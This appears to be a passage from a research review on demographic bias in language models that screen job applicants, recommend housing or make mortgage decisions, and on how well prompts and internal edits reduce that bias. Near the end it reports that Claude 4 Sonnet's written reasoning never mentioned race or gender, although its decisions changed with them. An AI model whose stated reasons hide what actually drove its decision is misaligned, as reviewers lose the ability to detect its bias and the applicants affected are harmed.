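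### Names, colleges and dialect

Models can infer an applicant's race from a single line of a CV and act on it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed the names from 111 CVs of people in information technology and added membership of a college alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly White. When the prompt also described the employer, four models were more likely to recommend interviewing applicants linked to the Black colleges, by at most 7.6 percentage points.

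A college also signals prestige and region, so the gap alone does not prove that the models reacted to race. Karvonen and Marks found better evidence by editing the models' internal calculations. As a model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, v. Using a separate set of invented cases, the researchers found the direction u that separates the average lists for Black and White people, and the midpoint b between those averages. They then replaced v with

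v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where u has length 1. This gives every applicant the same value, b, along that direction. The edit, which neutralised gender in the same way, cut the gap between the colleges to a low level. In the terms of the debate over what counts as a proxy, the models had used the college at least partly because it revealed race.

Most CVs contain several clues of this kind. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive phrases. In a check on 504 versions, four models identified the ethnicity of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time. They identified the White versions only 8% of the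 time, and when they failed, they mostly answered that they could not tell.

Dialect can affect a model's output even when no name is given. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which African American English, a dialect associated with Black Americans, led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. A cover letter's grammar could therefore count against its writer. There is less evidence on whether current models still do this. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares dialect with stated identity, but its refusal tests use open-ended writing tasks, not decisions about applicants.

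Housing has had less attention than hiring. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which a model consistently steered Black and White people towards neighbourhoods where their own race was the majority, especially in more segregated cities. Estate agents who do this break American housing law. A model can do it even when nobody asks for a particular kind of neighbour.

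### Why results point in opposite directions

Some experiments find that models favour White applicants and men, and others find the reverse, partly because they tested models of different ages. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether applicants should get a phone interview. They used 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose applicants with White names more often, by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The results for gender also shifted, from favouring men to favouring women or neither.

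However, GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, and some later models do not fit the pattern. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave invented university applications to Gemma 2B, a very small Google model from 2024. It admitted White applicants about 15 percentage points more often than equally qualified Black applicants.

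Gao and colleagues suspect that the change came from post-training, in which developers use selected examples to teach a model to follow instructions and social norms. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested this by comparing ten models before and after post-training. Among the study's 29 models, those with post-training selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In the ten matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%.

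Those percentages exaggerate how much post-training made the models prefer one group. Before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications either, so they were choosing almost at random. Post-training raised the weight on qualifications by 235% to 352%, so part of the growth in the effects of race and gender came from the models becoming able to do the task. The rest of the growth supports Gao and colleagues' explanation, but the result for disability shows that post-training did not help every disadvantaged group.

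The type of decision matters too. When Keita and colleagues asked for a salary estimate, all five models, including GPT-4o-mini, gave the male version a figure that was 1% to 2.8% higher on average. This can be consistent with the preference for women in Gao's yes-or-no test. A model might recommend more women for interview and still estimate lower pay for them, because its training text describes a world where women earn less on average.

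Keita's male and female CVs differed in their descriptions as well as their names, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 CVs the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where there was a detectable effect, these labels accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The descriptions accounted for the rest, so deleting the names would have removed only part of the gap.

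Some studies have a model choose between applicants, and others have it judge them one at a time. In a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) notes that no disparity between candidates was apparent when models evaluated CVs individually. Suppose a model rates two equally qualified candidates at 80.1 and 80.0 because of their names. If it must pick one, the first always wins, but if everyone above 70 gets an interview, the names make no difference. A forced-choice study can therefore show a large gap where a study of separate scores shows almost none.

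The wording of the request can also change the result. According to Keita and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) asked models to write emails telling applicants the outcome and found that White applicants did better than Hispanic ones, but that acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the prompt. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), however, translating the prompt into another language and back changed the estimated effects only slightly. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on how a study frames the task and on gendered language in the job description.

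Random variation in a model's scores can look like bias, or hide it. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, tested two of OpenAI's recent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 CVs. Neither model's scores showed a statistically significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin, and the average differences were no more than about a third of a point out of 100. But when the researchers ran the same CVs seven times, an average of 30% of the usual top five dropped off Luna's shortlist in each run, and 18% dropped off Sol's. If someone changed the name on a CV once and the candidate dropped off the shortlist, they could easily mistake random variation for bias.

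The study also tested JEV, a specialised program that returns probabilities instead of text. JEV gave nearly the same answers every time, so the researchers could detect effects as small as a tenth of a point. The largest effect it showed was 0.37 points. JEV's statistically significant results are therefore not evidence that it is more biased than the GPT-6 models. For an applicant just outside Luna's shortlist, the random variation probably matters more than any average difference between groups.

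### Telling the model not to discriminate

The obvious remedy for bias is to add an instruction to ignore traits such as race and gender, and this seemed to work in early tests. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions about 70 kinds of decision, from security clearances to dating, and either stated each person's race and gender or signalled them with a name. Karvonen and Marks report that simple instructions to ignore these traits were effective in that setting.

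Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. With short, generic prompts, the gaps were close to zero. When they made the task more realistic by adding the name, location and culture of a real employer, such as Meta, the gaps returned despite the instructions. Mistral Small's gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All of these gaps favoured Black candidates, and the models also favoured women.

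The researchers suspected that Meta's public statements about diversity were responsible, but removing them made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap in the Meta test. The gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, they used an older Claude model in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. An employer therefore can't assume that an instruction that worked in one test will still work after someone edits another part of the prompt.

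Reminders worked better in HireWatch. The table shows how much they reduced the share of unlawful questions for the median model, in percentage points.

| Memo | General reminder to obey the law | Reminder naming the laws | Excerpts from the laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Senior manager | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Company policy | 5.7 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Insurer | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.9 |

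Reminders that named the laws worked about as well as reminders that quoted them at length, which suggests that the models already had the information and had to be prompted to apply it. The reminder that named the laws cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's unlawful share, averaged over the four memos, from 36.9% to 1.2%. The same reminder cut the human professionals' share under the policy memo from 11.6% to 1.9%.

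The two studies are compatible. In HireWatch, a model could compare each question with a rule and leave out the unlawful ones. In Karvonen and Marks's test, the model could legitimately accept or reject any single CV, and the bias appeared only when the researchers compared decisions across many applicants. An instruction can more easily stop a model from asking about pregnancy than stop a name from slightly affecting how it assesses a CV.

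An instruction not to discriminate can make very small models more biased. When Nguyen and Tan gave Gemma 2B such an instruction for hiring decisions, their measure of racial bias rose by 137%. A more insistent version made the model reject everyone. Their measure compares the decisions that otherwise identical applicants of different races receive, so rejecting everyone gets a perfect score for equality. A test of an instruction therefore also has to report how many people the model accepts. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested models on economic guidance in an Indian setting. Adding a request to be fair and unbiased usually reduced the differences between groups but increased them in some models.

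There is the least evidence on whether instructions against bias reduce bias that operates through proxies. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) notes that there has been little research on this. It studies mortgage decisions in which the prompt gives the racial make-up of the neighbourhood but not the applicant's race. The college experiment is one of the few relevant tests, and the gap appeared there despite the instructions.

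In Karvonen and Marks's tests, editing a model's internal calculations worked better than giving it instructions. Editing kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, though it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Nguyen and Tan had less success with a similar method, which reduced Gemma's bias by 37% to 57% but could fail when they changed the prompt's format or stated the applicant's race. Editing also requires access to the model's inner workings, which an employer using a commercial chatbot does not have.

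If employers instead have someone check the model's reasons and recommendations, that person may not notice bias in either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned either. In an experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 528 people chose among applicants with advice from a simulated AI system. They were willing to follow the system's racial preference unless it was obvious. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that they did so up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.
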